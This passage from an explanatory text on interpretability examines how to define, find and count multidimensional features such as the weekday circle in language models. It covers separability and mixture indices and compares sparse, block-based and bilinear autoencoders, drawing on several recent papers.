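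M_ε(f) = max P( |v·f(t) + c| < ε √E[(v·f(t) + c)²] )

The direction v and the offset c define the line v·f + c = 0. The square root is the typical distance of the points from that line, where E is the average over texts. The researcher chooses a small number ε and finds the share of points that lie within ε times the typical distance of the line. The index is the largest such share for any line, and a high value means that the feature is close to a mixture. *Notes on Geometry Papers* gives the example of a plane in which 60 per cent of the points lie along one axis and 40 per cent along the other. The line along the first axis contains the larger share, so the index is about 0.6.

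The table applies both indices to regular shapes with equally likely points, with ε = 0.1.

| Shape | Separability index (bits) | Mixture index |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle (three breeds) | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Square (four seasons) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Heptagon (seven days) | 1.95 | 0.29 |
| Dodecagon (twelve months) | 1.58 | 0.25 |
| Continuous circle | infinite | 0.22 |

The heptagon's mixture index is much closer to the circle's than to the triangle's. This is the best statistical reason to treat the week as one feature and the three breeds as several.

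Points between the days would bring the mixture index even closer to the circle's. Engels and colleagues note that continuity lowers the index, although their definition does not require continuity. They looked for it in Mistral 7B using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early versions shifted towards the previous day on the circle, and the late versions towards the next.

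Neither index has a natural threshold, and the mixture index also depends on ε. With ε = 0.3, a band around one line can contain three corners of the heptagon, which raises the heptagon's index to 0.43. As ε shrinks to zero, the continuous circle's index does too, but the exact heptagon's index stays at 0.29.

The separability index has a similar problem. It is infinite for the continuous circle because one coordinate, measured with unlimited precision, gives unlimited information about the other. In practice researchers have to sort the points into bins, so the result for a circle depends on the bin width.

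### Searching a model for irreducible features

The definition only applies once we have a candidate, and a model's activation space contains far too many subspaces to test them all. Engels and colleagues get their candidates from sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder had only two dictionary elements for an irreducible plane, it would need both of them for nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty makes expensive. They therefore expect it to learn many elements in the same plane, at small angles to one another. The search has four steps:

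1. Cluster the dictionary elements by the angles between them. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues divided roughly 25,000 elements from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters.
2. Run the autoencoder on many activations and rebuild each one from the elements of a single cluster, leaving out all the others. Skip any activation for which no element of the cluster is active.
3. Find the principal components of the rebuilt activations and project the points onto the planes of components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
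4. Calculate both indices in each plane and average them over the planes.

The separability index is calculated by trying 1,000 angles in each plane and estimating the mutual information at each angle by counting points in a grid of 40 by 40 cells. For the mixture index, the search starts with some line and adjusts it over 10,000 steps to increase the share of points near it.

Engels and colleagues first tested the clustering and reconstruction steps on artificial data with a known structure. They placed points on two circles in perpendicular planes of a 10-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with 64 elements on them. The clustering separated the elements by plane, and the reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly.

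Clustering by angle also requires choosing a threshold. Mistral 7B's autoencoder had 65,536 elements, too many for the method Engels and colleagues had used on GPT-2. They instead linked each element to its two nearest neighbours, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected group as a cluster. On the idealised heptagon, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, so they stay linked. Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90 but end up in the same cluster because a chain of neighbours connects them. A threshold of 0.7 would break the chain into seven clusters of one day each. When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold in Mistral, low values merged everything into one cluster, high values isolated every element, and the weekday cluster appeared in between.

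### How the weekday circle scored

In GPT-2, most clusters have a separability index below 0.2 bits and a mixture index above 0.4, according to *Notes on Geometry Papers*. In the plane that shows the weekday circle best, Engels and colleagues measured a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Both values are further from irreducible than the ideal heptagon's. This is probably because the strength of the weekday signal varies, which spreads each day's points along a ray, and because the cluster also responds to some non-weekday tokens.

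To rank the clusters, they multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index. Out of 1,000 clusters, days came 9th, months 28th and years of the twentieth century 15th. They also sorted the clusters by each index separately and scored each one by the smaller of its two positions. By that score, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

These rankings show that the indices agree fairly well with human judgement. They are weaker evidence that the indices alone can be used to find irreducible features, because Engels and colleagues had found the three circles by looking at plots of about 500 clusters. A high rank also does not establish that a feature is irreducible. The triangle of dog breeds would get a product score of 0.31 (0.92 × 0.33), while a cluster with indices of 0.2 and 0.4 would get only 0.12.

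The weekday cluster's mixture index is 47.5 per cent, which is not low in absolute terms either. In the earlier version of the paper, Engels and colleagues judged an artificial feature "likely a mixture" when 36 per cent of its points lay close to one line, and unlikely to be one at 18 per cent, although they may have used a different ε there. Their argument for the weekdays therefore depends on a comparison with other clusters in the same model, and more on the separability index than on the mixture index.

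Computing the separability index only in planes can also miss dependence that involves three dimensions. Suppose the data consist of four equally likely points at alternate corners of a cube: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Any two coordinates are independent, so if the principal components lie along the cube's edges, the index is zero in each plane spanned by two of them. But each coordinate is the product of the other two, and the index in the full space is 0.81 bits.

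Engels and colleagues say they may have missed features of this kind. They were surprised to find so few interpretable multidimensional features and could not explain why. Most such features might need more than two dimensions, the clustering might be too weak to find them, some high-scoring clusters might have a meaning nobody has recognised, or few such features might exist.

### The result depends on the texts

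The distribution p comes from the texts, so the same model can have different features when it is given different texts. Suppose the places in a collection of texts lie at the four corners of a rectangle on the map and are equally common. Latitude and longitude are then independent, and the feature is separable. If the texts never mention the south-western corner, every place in the south is also in the east, and the separability index rises from 0 to 0.25 bits without any change to the model.

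Most of the Earth's surface is ocean, and texts mention some regions far more than others, so latitude and longitude are unlikely to be exactly independent in any real collection of texts. Whether they count as one feature or two depends on how much dependence we are willing to ignore.

This is less of a problem if p is the distribution of the model's training data, because that data shaped the model. But if a researcher chose the texts, for example by listing prompts about calendars, the index partly measures the researcher's choice.

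### Independent features at an angle

The ban on stretching matters when a model represents features along directions that aren't perpendicular. In the earlier example of "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), suppose each feature's strength is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. The four possible activations are then (2, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 2). No rotation makes the coordinates independent, and the separability index is 0.5 bits. The test therefore fails to separate two features that are independent by construction. This failure matters little if features are nearly orthogonal, as the multidimensional superposition hypothesis requires.

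Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, does allow for slanted directions. It tries to recover independent signals from measurements that mix them, such as several voices recorded by several microphones. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) credits the statistician Cardoso with extending it to independent groups of signals, where signals within a group may depend on one another. Independent subspace analysis, as this extension is called, is close to the separability half of the criterion by Engels and colleagues.

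*Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* writes the observation as x = Ae, where e lists all the groups and the mixing matrix A can stretch and slant them. We rescale the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. The "cat" and "happy" parallelogram then becomes a square, and a rotation can separate the two features.

Independent subspace analysis can identify each group's subspace but not the axes within it, because any rotation inside a group fits the data equally well, as in the weekday plane. Interpretability researchers cannot apply it directly to a whole activation space, because it assumes that the groups have fewer dimensions in total than the observation, and in superposition they have far more. The autoencoder and the clustering avoid this problem by isolating one candidate at a time.

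### The result ignores the model's computation

Both indices depend only on where the points lie. Two models could have identical activations at one layer but different later layers. To add three days, one might rotate the weekday circle by three steps, while the other might recognise each day separately and look up the answer in a table. The indices would be the same for both, though it is more natural to say the first uses one circular feature and the second uses seven day features.

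Conversely, a feature can be separable in its statistics but not in the computation that uses it. Even if latitude and longitude were statistically independent, a model that estimates the distance between two cities would have to combine them, because a degree of longitude at 60 degrees north covers half the distance it covers at the equator.

Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on computation before choosing the statistical one. Given a fixed set of prompts and a subspace of the activation space, we take the activations from two prompts and replace the part of the first that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the second. If the model's answer always changes to the answer for the second prompt, the subspace is a "representation space" for that task. The whole activation space trivially passes this test, so the smallest subspace that passes is the interesting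 one. A representation space is reducible if it divides into two perpendicular representation spaces, and the model can process them separately, add the results, and still give the same answer.

They decided against using the definition based on computation as their main one because it requires a specific set of prompts, so researchers could not use it to search for features they had not already thought of. They acknowledge that the definition they adopted is limited by being purely statistical, and they separately tested whether models use the circles by intervening on them. Under the definition based on computation, the number of features would also depend on the task. A model might need only latitude to answer questions about climate, but both latitude and longitude together to answer questions about distance.

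### Do values that exclude each other form one feature?

Later work keeps the independence condition but treats mutual exclusion as a reason to group features rather than split them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides a whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible. Huang and Hahn expect each subspace to work like a variable in a program, which can have many possible values but only one at a time. For example, a subspace might encode the subject of a sentence, which could be Alice or Bob but not both.

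Training can lead a small network to store different groups of features in separate subspaces. In one experiment, a network had to compress 40 artificial features into 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one feature in each group was active at a time. After training, the network stored each group in superposition inside its own five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were perpendicular.

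To find such subspaces without knowing the features, Huang and Hahn use the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. If a subspace contains only one group, the projected points lie on a few lines and have close neighbours. If it mixes parts of two groups, the points spread over whole planes and their neighbours are further away. The method learns a rotation that minimises these distances. It starts with many small subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information, divided by their combined number of dimensions, stays above a threshold. As with the indices, the researcher chooses the threshold, and the number of subspaces depends on it.

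Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2, using tasks for which earlier research had identified what information the model passes along. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect on the output was in a few subspaces, with 0 meaning evenly spread. Their subspaces scored 0.71 on average, against 0.21 for random ones and 0.56 for the best alternative. This suggests that the subspaces correspond to something in the model's computation, which the statistical indices alone cannot show.

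Huang and Hahn suggest that each of their groups is one irreducible feature in the sense of Engels and colleagues, because its members depend on each other and are independent of other groups. This claim holds under the separability condition but conflicts with the mixture condition. Each of the 20 features in the toy network lies along its own ray, so any four fit in a four-dimensional slice of the group's subspace, which holds a fifth of the active points. The group is therefore a mixture by the exact definition. Dog breeds show the conflict most clearly, since Huang and Hahn would treat "breed" as one variable, while Engels and colleagues use it as their example of a reducible feature.

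The two approaches can agree on the weekdays only if the days lie in a plane. If a model placed all seven days equally far apart, they would form the six-dimensional equivalent of a triangle. Six of the seven would lie in the same five-dimensional slice, so the mixture index would be 6/7, or 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the heptagon. The days exclude one another equally in both arrangements, so Huang and Hahn's reasoning gives one variable either way. For Engels and colleagues, the count depends on whether the model represents the days in fewer dimensions than seven unrelated items would need.

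## Why does one tool report one feature where another reports dozens?

A test for irreducibility can only be applied to a candidate feature, and the candidates come from tools that have already divided a model's activations into units. Different tools can produce very different numbers of units from the same material. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared two tools on the names of the months in Mistral 7B. They selected the units that respond to these names and got 77 from a standard sparse autoencoder and eight from a tool whose units are small subspaces.

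### How many directions cover a circle

Suppose a tool has to describe each point on a circle of radius 1 as one direction multiplied by a non-negative strength. For a point at an angle φ from the direction, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin² φ. If we allow a squared error of up to 1 per cent, φ can be at most 5.74 degrees, so each direction covers an arc of 11.48 degrees. Covering the whole circle takes 360/11.48 = 31.4 arcs, which rounds up to 32 directions.

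If the tool can use two directions at a time, three directions are enough to represent every point on the circle exactly. If we place them 120 degrees apart, each point lies between two neighbouring directions and is a sum of those two with non-negative strengths. A tool whose units are planes needs only one unit, with two coordinates for the position in the plane.

The number of directions also depends on other choices. If strengths can be negative, each direction also covers the opposite arc, so 16 directions are enough. Without negative strengths, a tolerance of 0.01 per cent requires 315. If only the seven weekdays ever occur, seven are enough.

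Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature needs a D-dimensional subspace and the tool can use at most k directions at a time, with k smaller than D, the number of directions is at least

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((D−k)/k)

Here t is the length of the activations, ε is the largest distance we allow between an activation and its reconstruction, and C is a constant that does not depend on ε. For the circle with one active direction, the exponent is 1, so reducing the error to a tenth requires ten times as many directions. In a six-dimensional subspace, the exponent is 5 with one active direction and 1 with three. If the tool can use six directions at a time, and their strengths can be positive or negative, six directions are enough for any precision.

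The theorem assumes that the feature's values fill at least a small patch of a sphere in the subspace. A curve that winds through six dimensions doesn't fill such a patch, and the number of single directions needed to cover it grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The rapid growth therefore applies to features with many independent degrees of freedom, not to every feature that needs many dimensions.

In an experiment on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many elements of a standard autoencoder contributed most to representing each feature. When the autoencoder could use 64 elements per activation, a 16-dimensional feature took about 32 of them, or two per dimension. When they halved the limit to 32, the same feature spread over about 647 elements and the reconstruction got worse. A four-dimensional feature stayed near eight elements throughout.

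### Why the sparsity penalty adds directions

Autoencoders for language models usually have dozens of active elements per token, enough to describe a circle with three or four directions. But the sparsity penalty favours more directions, just as it favoured a separate Tuesday element over a pair of coordinates.

The table shows the penalty for evenly spaced directions when the autoencoder reconstructs every point exactly.

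| Directions | Average sum of strengths | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 1.013 | 1.020 |
| 32 | 1.003 | 1.005 |

The sum cannot fall below 1, because arrows of length one cannot reach the circle with a smaller total strength. Each doubling brings the average closer to 1, but by much less than the previous doubling did.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this happens in any subspace of two or more dimensions, at least for features that fill a whole sphere. Even if the dictionary already contains a complete set of perpendicular axes, adding any other direction in the subspace lowers the expected loss, as long as the penalty isn't too large. The proof assumes that the tool finds the best possible strengths for every activation, which a real encoder may not do. The proof also doesn't cover autoencoders that replace the penalty with a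 fixed number of active elements.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed the effect when they trained autoencoders of increasing size only on points from a circle. The larger autoencoders spread their elements around the circle, with each element active on a short arc, and reached a slightly lower loss. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of elements on the circle.

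### Compact capture and tiling

In a language model the circle is only one of many things in the activation. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe this situation with what they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + f₃(m₃) + …

Each mᵢ is a point on a smooth curve or surface, fᵢ places that point in activation space, and only a few terms are present at a time. This formula confines each feature to a particular shape, whereas the hypothesis of Engels and colleagues allowed a feature to take any value in its subspace. If every shape is a ray, the formula reduces to the one-direction hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula as a working model and don't claim that real networks satisfy it.

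Bhalla and colleagues use the model to define what it means for an autoencoder to find a manifold. In compact capture, a fixed group of elements, no more numerous than the subspace's dimensions, reconstructs every point of the manifold to within a small error. The elements' strengths then act as coordinates. In tiling, different elements respond to different regions of the manifold. They call tiling shattering if the regions hardly overlap, as when seven elements each detect a different day of the week, and dilution if several redundant elements cover each region.

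The size limit for compact capture is slightly too strict for a standard autoencoder. Two directions with non-negative strengths can only produce points in the wedge between them, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three directions. This hardly affects the results, because the groups that Bhalla and colleagues found were much larger.

They first tested their definitions on artificial activations with 128 dimensions. They built 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and made each data point by adding together points from four of them. They trained autoencoders with 512 elements that keep only the k strongest elements for each data point, using nine values of k between 3 and 25. At low k, individual elements represented several unrelated manifolds. At intermediate k, small groups of elements each represented one manifold, and at high k the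 manifolds were spread over many redundant elements.

The best value of k depended on the measure. Groups of the right size reconstructed their manifolds best when k was near 4, but the pattern of which elements fire together matched the true manifolds most cleanly when k was between 8 and 16. Four of these manifolds take up about ten dimensions on average, so the higher range is closer to the number needed for a complete description.

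To test a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 elements each. The concepts included weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. For each concept, they repeatedly added the element that explained the most remaining variation and recorded how well the group reconstructed the manifold. None of the types achieved compact capture. Reconstruction kept improving as they added elements well beyond the dimension of the subspace, and they report that the total number of elements involved is often about ten times that dimension.

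The elements for years illustrate dilution. Most of the autoencoders had some elements that respond to a year's last digit, and so activate every ten years along the curve, and others that respond to the decade. A reader could not tell from any single element that the years lie on a curve. Some of the extra elements may come from the prompts, however. For example, the weekday prompts also varied the time of day, and an autoencoder needs elements for that too.

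Pairs of elements tend to fire on the same inputs in compact capture and on different inputs in shattering, with a mixture of both in dilution. Bhalla and colleagues could recover the groups for colours, days and temperature from these firing patterns. They could not recover them from the angles between elements, which Engels and colleagues had used to form their clusters.

### Can manifolds use up a growing dictionary?

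If tiling a common shape with more elements always lowers the loss a little, a larger autoencoder might use its additional elements for that instead of for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this possibility by assuming that the i-th most common feature appears in a share of the activations proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n elements reduce the loss on a feature to n^−β.

The gain from the n-th element on a common manifold then falls as n^−(1+β), and the gain from giving the i-th feature its first element falls as i^−(1+α). As the dictionary grows, most elements go wherever the gain falls more slowly. If α is smaller than β, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller than α, the number grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times as large yields only five times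 as many features.

One manifold is enough to cause the problem. In a simulation with α = 0.5, Michaud and colleagues made the most common feature a manifold with a very small β and all the others simple on-off features. An autoencoder with 100 million elements learned only 3 million features, because it used nearly all its other elements on the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues did not establish whether this happens in practice. They measured a β of about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the higher-dimensional spheres could occupy at least 10,000 elements. But all the points on these spheres had the same length. When the lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two elements per dimension. Real features vary in intensity, as the weekday circle in GPT-2 does, and they consider this the strongest argument against the worry.

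Their estimate of α is less convincing. They ranked the elements of two autoencoders for Gemma 2, a Google language model, by how often each fires, and found that the frequency falls with the rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. From this they infer an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative. Their model does not allow a negative α, but such a value points towards the harmless case.

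They also looked for direct signs of tiling. If thousands of elements covered one low-dimensional shape, many would point in almost the same direction as a neighbour. Few did in the Gemma autoencoders. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 elements with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, these neighbours did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. This rules out massive tiling of a few shapes in these autoencoders, but not the modest dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

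### Each design presupposes a geometry

A small calculation suggests why the tiling that minimises the penalty works at only one length. If 32 elements are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.98 on the projection lets each one fire only within 11 degrees of its own direction. At twice the radius, the same threshold lets an element fire up to 61 degrees away, so about eleven elements are active at once. At half the radius, none are.

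Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Projecting Assumptions* that each encoder can pick out only regions of a certain form. A ReLU element is active on everything beyond a flat boundary, and so is a JumpReLU element, which sets strengths below a learned threshold to zero. Both designs therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest elements, assume that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

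Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points. In the first test, the clusters lay in a plane, some so close to the origin that no straight line could separate them from the rest. Measured by F1 (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms), the best ReLU and JumpReLU elements scored a perfect 1 on an outlying cluster but at most 0.5 on a cluster near the origin. In the second test, five clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK autoencoder explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variation only if k, the number of elements it uses for each input, exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other designs used more elements for clusters with more dimensions.

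Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, and their reassuring results may not extend to TopK autoencoders. Doubling an activation does not change which projections are largest, so apart from the effect of offsets, a TopK autoencoder can tile a circle at every intensity.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which each element has a location in activation space and responds to activations nearby. The elements' strengths always add up to 1. SpaDE's best elements identified both kinds of cluster perfectly, but the experiments covered only mutually exclusive concepts. Bhalla and colleagues show that the design cannot separate manifolds that occur together. If a text mentions both a weekday and a month, the activation is the sum of two points, and a nearby element stands for that combination. Covering every pair would take 7 × 12 = 84 locations,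 whereas separate directions for the days and months would take 19. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62 per cent of the variance.

### Blocks of directions

The subspace-aware autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi keeps the additive form but makes each unit a block of r directions. For block k, the encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix Eₖ to get a vector of r coordinates, which may be negative. The autoencoder keeps the s blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest and sets the others to zero. It then multiplies each remaining block's coordinates by a second matrix, Dₖ, and adds the resulting vectors to reconstruct x.

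Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σₖ ‖DₖEₖ‖∗

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the first term is averaged over the activations. The second term is a penalty on the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the factors by which the matrix DₖEₖ stretches its principal directions. It pushes the smallest factors towards zero, so a block can end up using fewer than r dimensions. Within a block, no penalty applies to the individual coordinates, which removes the incentive to add directions between the axes. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if the data consist of a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, the lowest loss comes from sending practically everything to one block. They have no such proof for several features at once.

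On GPT-2 they used 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active at a time. That makes 24,576 directions and 120 active numbers, and they gave the standard autoencoders the same totals. The table compares the results with those of the best standard autoencoder on each measure.

| Measure | Blocks | Best standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
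| Absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Match with a verbal description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The reconstruction score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. The blocks lose 1.3 per cent of the possible score, about four times as much as the best standard autoencoder. Absorption occurs when the main elements for a concept do not activate on some of its cases because other elements represent those cases instead. The blocks have lower absorption figures, which indicates that they cover their concepts more completely.

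In the fourth test, a linear classifier had to identify which weekday, colour or animal a text mentioned, using one block or up to six standard elements. Dalili and Mahdavi chose the elements by how well each detects the family as a whole. An element that fires only when a text mentions Tuesday is a poor detector of weekdays, so they may have left out the elements that would have done best, which could explain part of the 17-point difference.

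### Units made of products

Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, go further and give up the linear encoder. Their tool works with xxᵀ, the table of all products of two entries of the activation. Each unit has a symmetric matrix Wᵢ, and its activation is

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

In the plane that contains the weekday circle, the identity matrix gives z = x₁² + x₂². Since z equals 1 on every day of the idealised week, one unit can detect the whole circle, which no single linear element can do.

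But this unit's activation doesn't reveal which day it is. To reconstruct xxᵀ on the circle, the tool needs two more units, which measure x₁² − x₂² and 2x₁x₂. To find the day, a researcher can instead project the original activation onto the directions that make up the first unit's matrix, which is how Dooms and colleagues produce their plots. So even this tool reports one unit if it only has to detect the circle, but three if it has to reconstruct it. Also, x and −x have the same products, so if twelve months lay evenly on a circle centred on zero, the tool would need the rest of the activation to distinguish January from July.

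Training minimizes the squared error in reconstructing xxᵀ as a sum of the matrices Wᵢ weighted by zᵢ, plus a penalty on density. A unit's density is 0 if it responds to a single token in the batch and 1 if it responds equally to all of them. Unlike the penalty on strengths, the density penalty doesn't change when all of a unit's activations shrink by the same factor.

A unit's dimension depends on how the tool builds the unit's matrix from a shared set of directions. In the atomic version, each unit gets one direction. In the composite version, each unit is a weighted combination of a few directions. Training determines how the directions are distributed among the units, but only 0.1 per cent of all possible weights can be nonzero. The quadratic version doesn't limit the share of nonzero weights.

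Dooms and colleagues trained all three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Across the layers they tested, the quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic. This shows that combinations of directions help within this family of tools. The comparison with a standard TopK autoencoder is looser than Dalili and Mahdavi's, because the autoencoder's error had to be converted to the space of products and the number of active bilinear units has no fixed limit.

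### Discovery or assumption?

One objection to both tools is that their design determines the answer, since a tool with blocks of six directions will report features of up to six dimensions whatever the model does. Some of the evidence supports this. In a test on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the nuclear-norm penalty reduced the effective dimension of blocks assigned to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, so a user who didn't know the features' true dimension would still have taken them for multidimensional ones.

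Blocks can also merge concepts that belong apart. One block in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. Engels and colleagues had found days, months and years in three separate clusters. The tool is penalized for each active block, however many of the block's dimensions it uses, which favors putting concepts that often occur together into the same block.

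The bilinear results also depend on the tool's design. In the composite version, five dimensions are enough to describe most units at the layer Dooms and colleagues examined, but in the quadratic version, most units use nearly all the available dimensions. Dooms and colleagues conclude that the low-dimensional structure appears only when the tool requires it.

But the objection applies equally to standard autoencoders, which assume that every unit is one-dimensional. We therefore need comparisons that don't depend on either assumption. One is to compare error at equal description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the dictionary and the strengths for each activation. Blocks that are too large use extra bits on unused coordinates, and blocks that are too small use extra bits on long lists of active units.

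The GPT-2 comparison was not equal in this sense. If all combinations are equally likely, specifying which 20 of 4,096 blocks are active takes about 180 bits, while specifying 120 of 24,576 single elements takes about 1,090. The coordinates in the blocks need 120 additional bits for their signs, so the blocks use about 790 fewer bits per activation overall. At eight bits per number, that is enough to encode about twelve more active blocks, which might shrink or close the gap in reconstruction. Varying the block size for each concept would be even more informative. If the shortest description used blocks of two for months and blocks of one for most other things, those sizes would be a finding about the model.

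A second comparison is the effect of interventions. When Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of Mistral's activation that lies in one block's subspace, the total probability of the model naming a month fell from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent. Removing a different block that also responds to months left it at 85.9 per cent. The first block therefore affects whether the model names a month at all, but twelve separate month elements could have the same effect together. The evidence would favour one block over twelve elements only if moving along the ring inside the block changed which month the model names, and did so more reliably than strengthening and weakening the single elements. Dooms and colleagues have left causal tests of their units to future work.

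The third is stability, or whether repeated training finds the same units. Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the density penalty. The spaces that their units cover together agreed by more than 90 per cent when the penalties were similar, but the individual units agreed by only 15 to 50 per cent. Bhalla and colleagues similarly found that single elements matched poorly across different standard autoencoders on Llama, while the elements' joint responses to a given manifold matched well.

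Agreement on the whole space is weak evidence, because any two tools that reconstruct the same activations well must preserve much of the same information. The count depends on how a tool divides that space into units, and the tools agree little on that division. The match on single manifolds is more encouraging, but Bhalla and colleagues chose those manifolds before making the comparison.

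## Is every curve built from one-dimensional atoms?

Different tools divide a curve differently, but this would matter less if one division were correct and the tools were too small to find all of it. Peng and colleagues argue for something close to this. If their form of the one-direction hypothesis holds, only one efficient list of directions, which they call atoms, can account for a model's activations. An autoencoder of limited size finds the most common atoms first, and a shape such as the circle of months can appear because the strengths of several atoms vary together. The circle would then count as many features, and only one way of dividing it into them would be correct.

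### Why an efficient list would be unique

Peng and colleagues start from the formula that writes an activation as a sum of strengths times directions. They assume that strengths cannot be negative and that at most K of them are positive for any one text. The directions must also be independent enough to keep different texts apart. For any list of numbers v with at most 2K non-zero entries, positive or negative, the directions must satisfy

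‖v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + v₃a₃ + …‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If two texts had different strengths but the same activation, subtracting one list of strengths from the other would give up to 2K non-zero numbers whose combined vector is zero. The inequality rules this out, so the activation determines the strengths. Reading them may still take a non-linear calculation, because linear readability is, as Garg and colleagues show, a stronger requirement.

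The texts must also be varied enough, a condition called K-richness. For every set of K atoms, there must be texts that use only those atoms, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all. For example, if K is 2 and the atoms are "Monday" and "January", the ratio between their strengths must take infinitely many values across the texts that use only those two atoms.

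Under these conditions, no other dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly while using fewer than K entries per text. A dictionary with fewer directions in total needs at least 2K entries for some text, and one with the same number of directions and the same K must be the original. These results assume that the competing dictionaries satisfy the same inequality.

A dictionary could instead give each combination of a weekday and a month its own direction. It would have 84 directions instead of 19, but would need only one entry per text instead of two. This dictionary fails if the strengths of the day and the month vary independently, because each direction captures only one ratio between them. Without this richness, if the ratio never varied, the 84 directions would work perfectly and the list of 19 would no longer be the only efficient one.

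Another theorem covers almost every choice of directions in a d-dimensional space. If the number of directions is reduced by a fraction s, describing some text exactly takes at least 1 + (d − 1)s entries. In 3,072 dimensions, that means at least 32 entries for a dictionary that is 1 per cent too small, and at least 309 for one that is 10 per cent too small. Such dictionaries can still describe the activations approximately, which is all that autoencoders do in practice.

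### What a smaller dictionary finds

Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately accurate. They compare how often an atom occurs with the combined frequency of all the atoms that are too rare to fit. If pᵢ is the probability that atom i is active in a text, a well-trained dictionary of size m contains a close match for it whenever

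pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where T(m) is the sum of these probabilities over every atom outside the m most common, and C does not depend on m.

In their illustration, a person sees a tree beside a sidewalk every morning and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes both "sidewalktree" and another word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for the tree and the sidewalk are then more efficient. The argument holds only if the two sometimes occur apart, and the theorem makes this a condition on every pair of atoms.

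The theorem's guarantee is weak. Suppose the i-th most common atom occurs with a probability proportional to i^−α. For α above 1, the number of atoms that a dictionary of size m is guaranteed to recover grows in proportion to m^(1−1/α). With α = 2, a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed only ten times as many atoms. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. For α below 1 the theorem gives no guarantee, and both exponents that Michaud and colleagues measured in Gemma autoencoders were below 1. Those exponents describe dictionary elements, whose frequencies may differ from those of atoms, but they still make the experiments on real models more important than the theorem.

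### Features that split and return

Feature splitting is one of the main reasons to doubt that a final list of features exists. A small autoencoder may have one element for all words beginning with "a", while a larger one has separate elements for "ab", "ap" and "as" and none for the whole group. If every increase in size produced finer divisions, splitting would never arrive at a final list.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting as an intermediate stage. Suppose a text about a cat activates the atoms "pet" and "cat", and a text about a dog activates "pet" and "dog". An autoencoder with only one element for these texts learns a mixture of all three atoms, dominated by "pet". With two elements, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no element responds to pets in general. With three, it can learn each atom separately. Peng and colleagues call the mixtures molecules and predict that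 broad elements lost at intermediate autoencoder sizes should return at larger ones.

Words beginning with "a" follow this pattern in autoencoders trained on one of their models. The table shows the share of each group that the best single element for the letter "a" detected.

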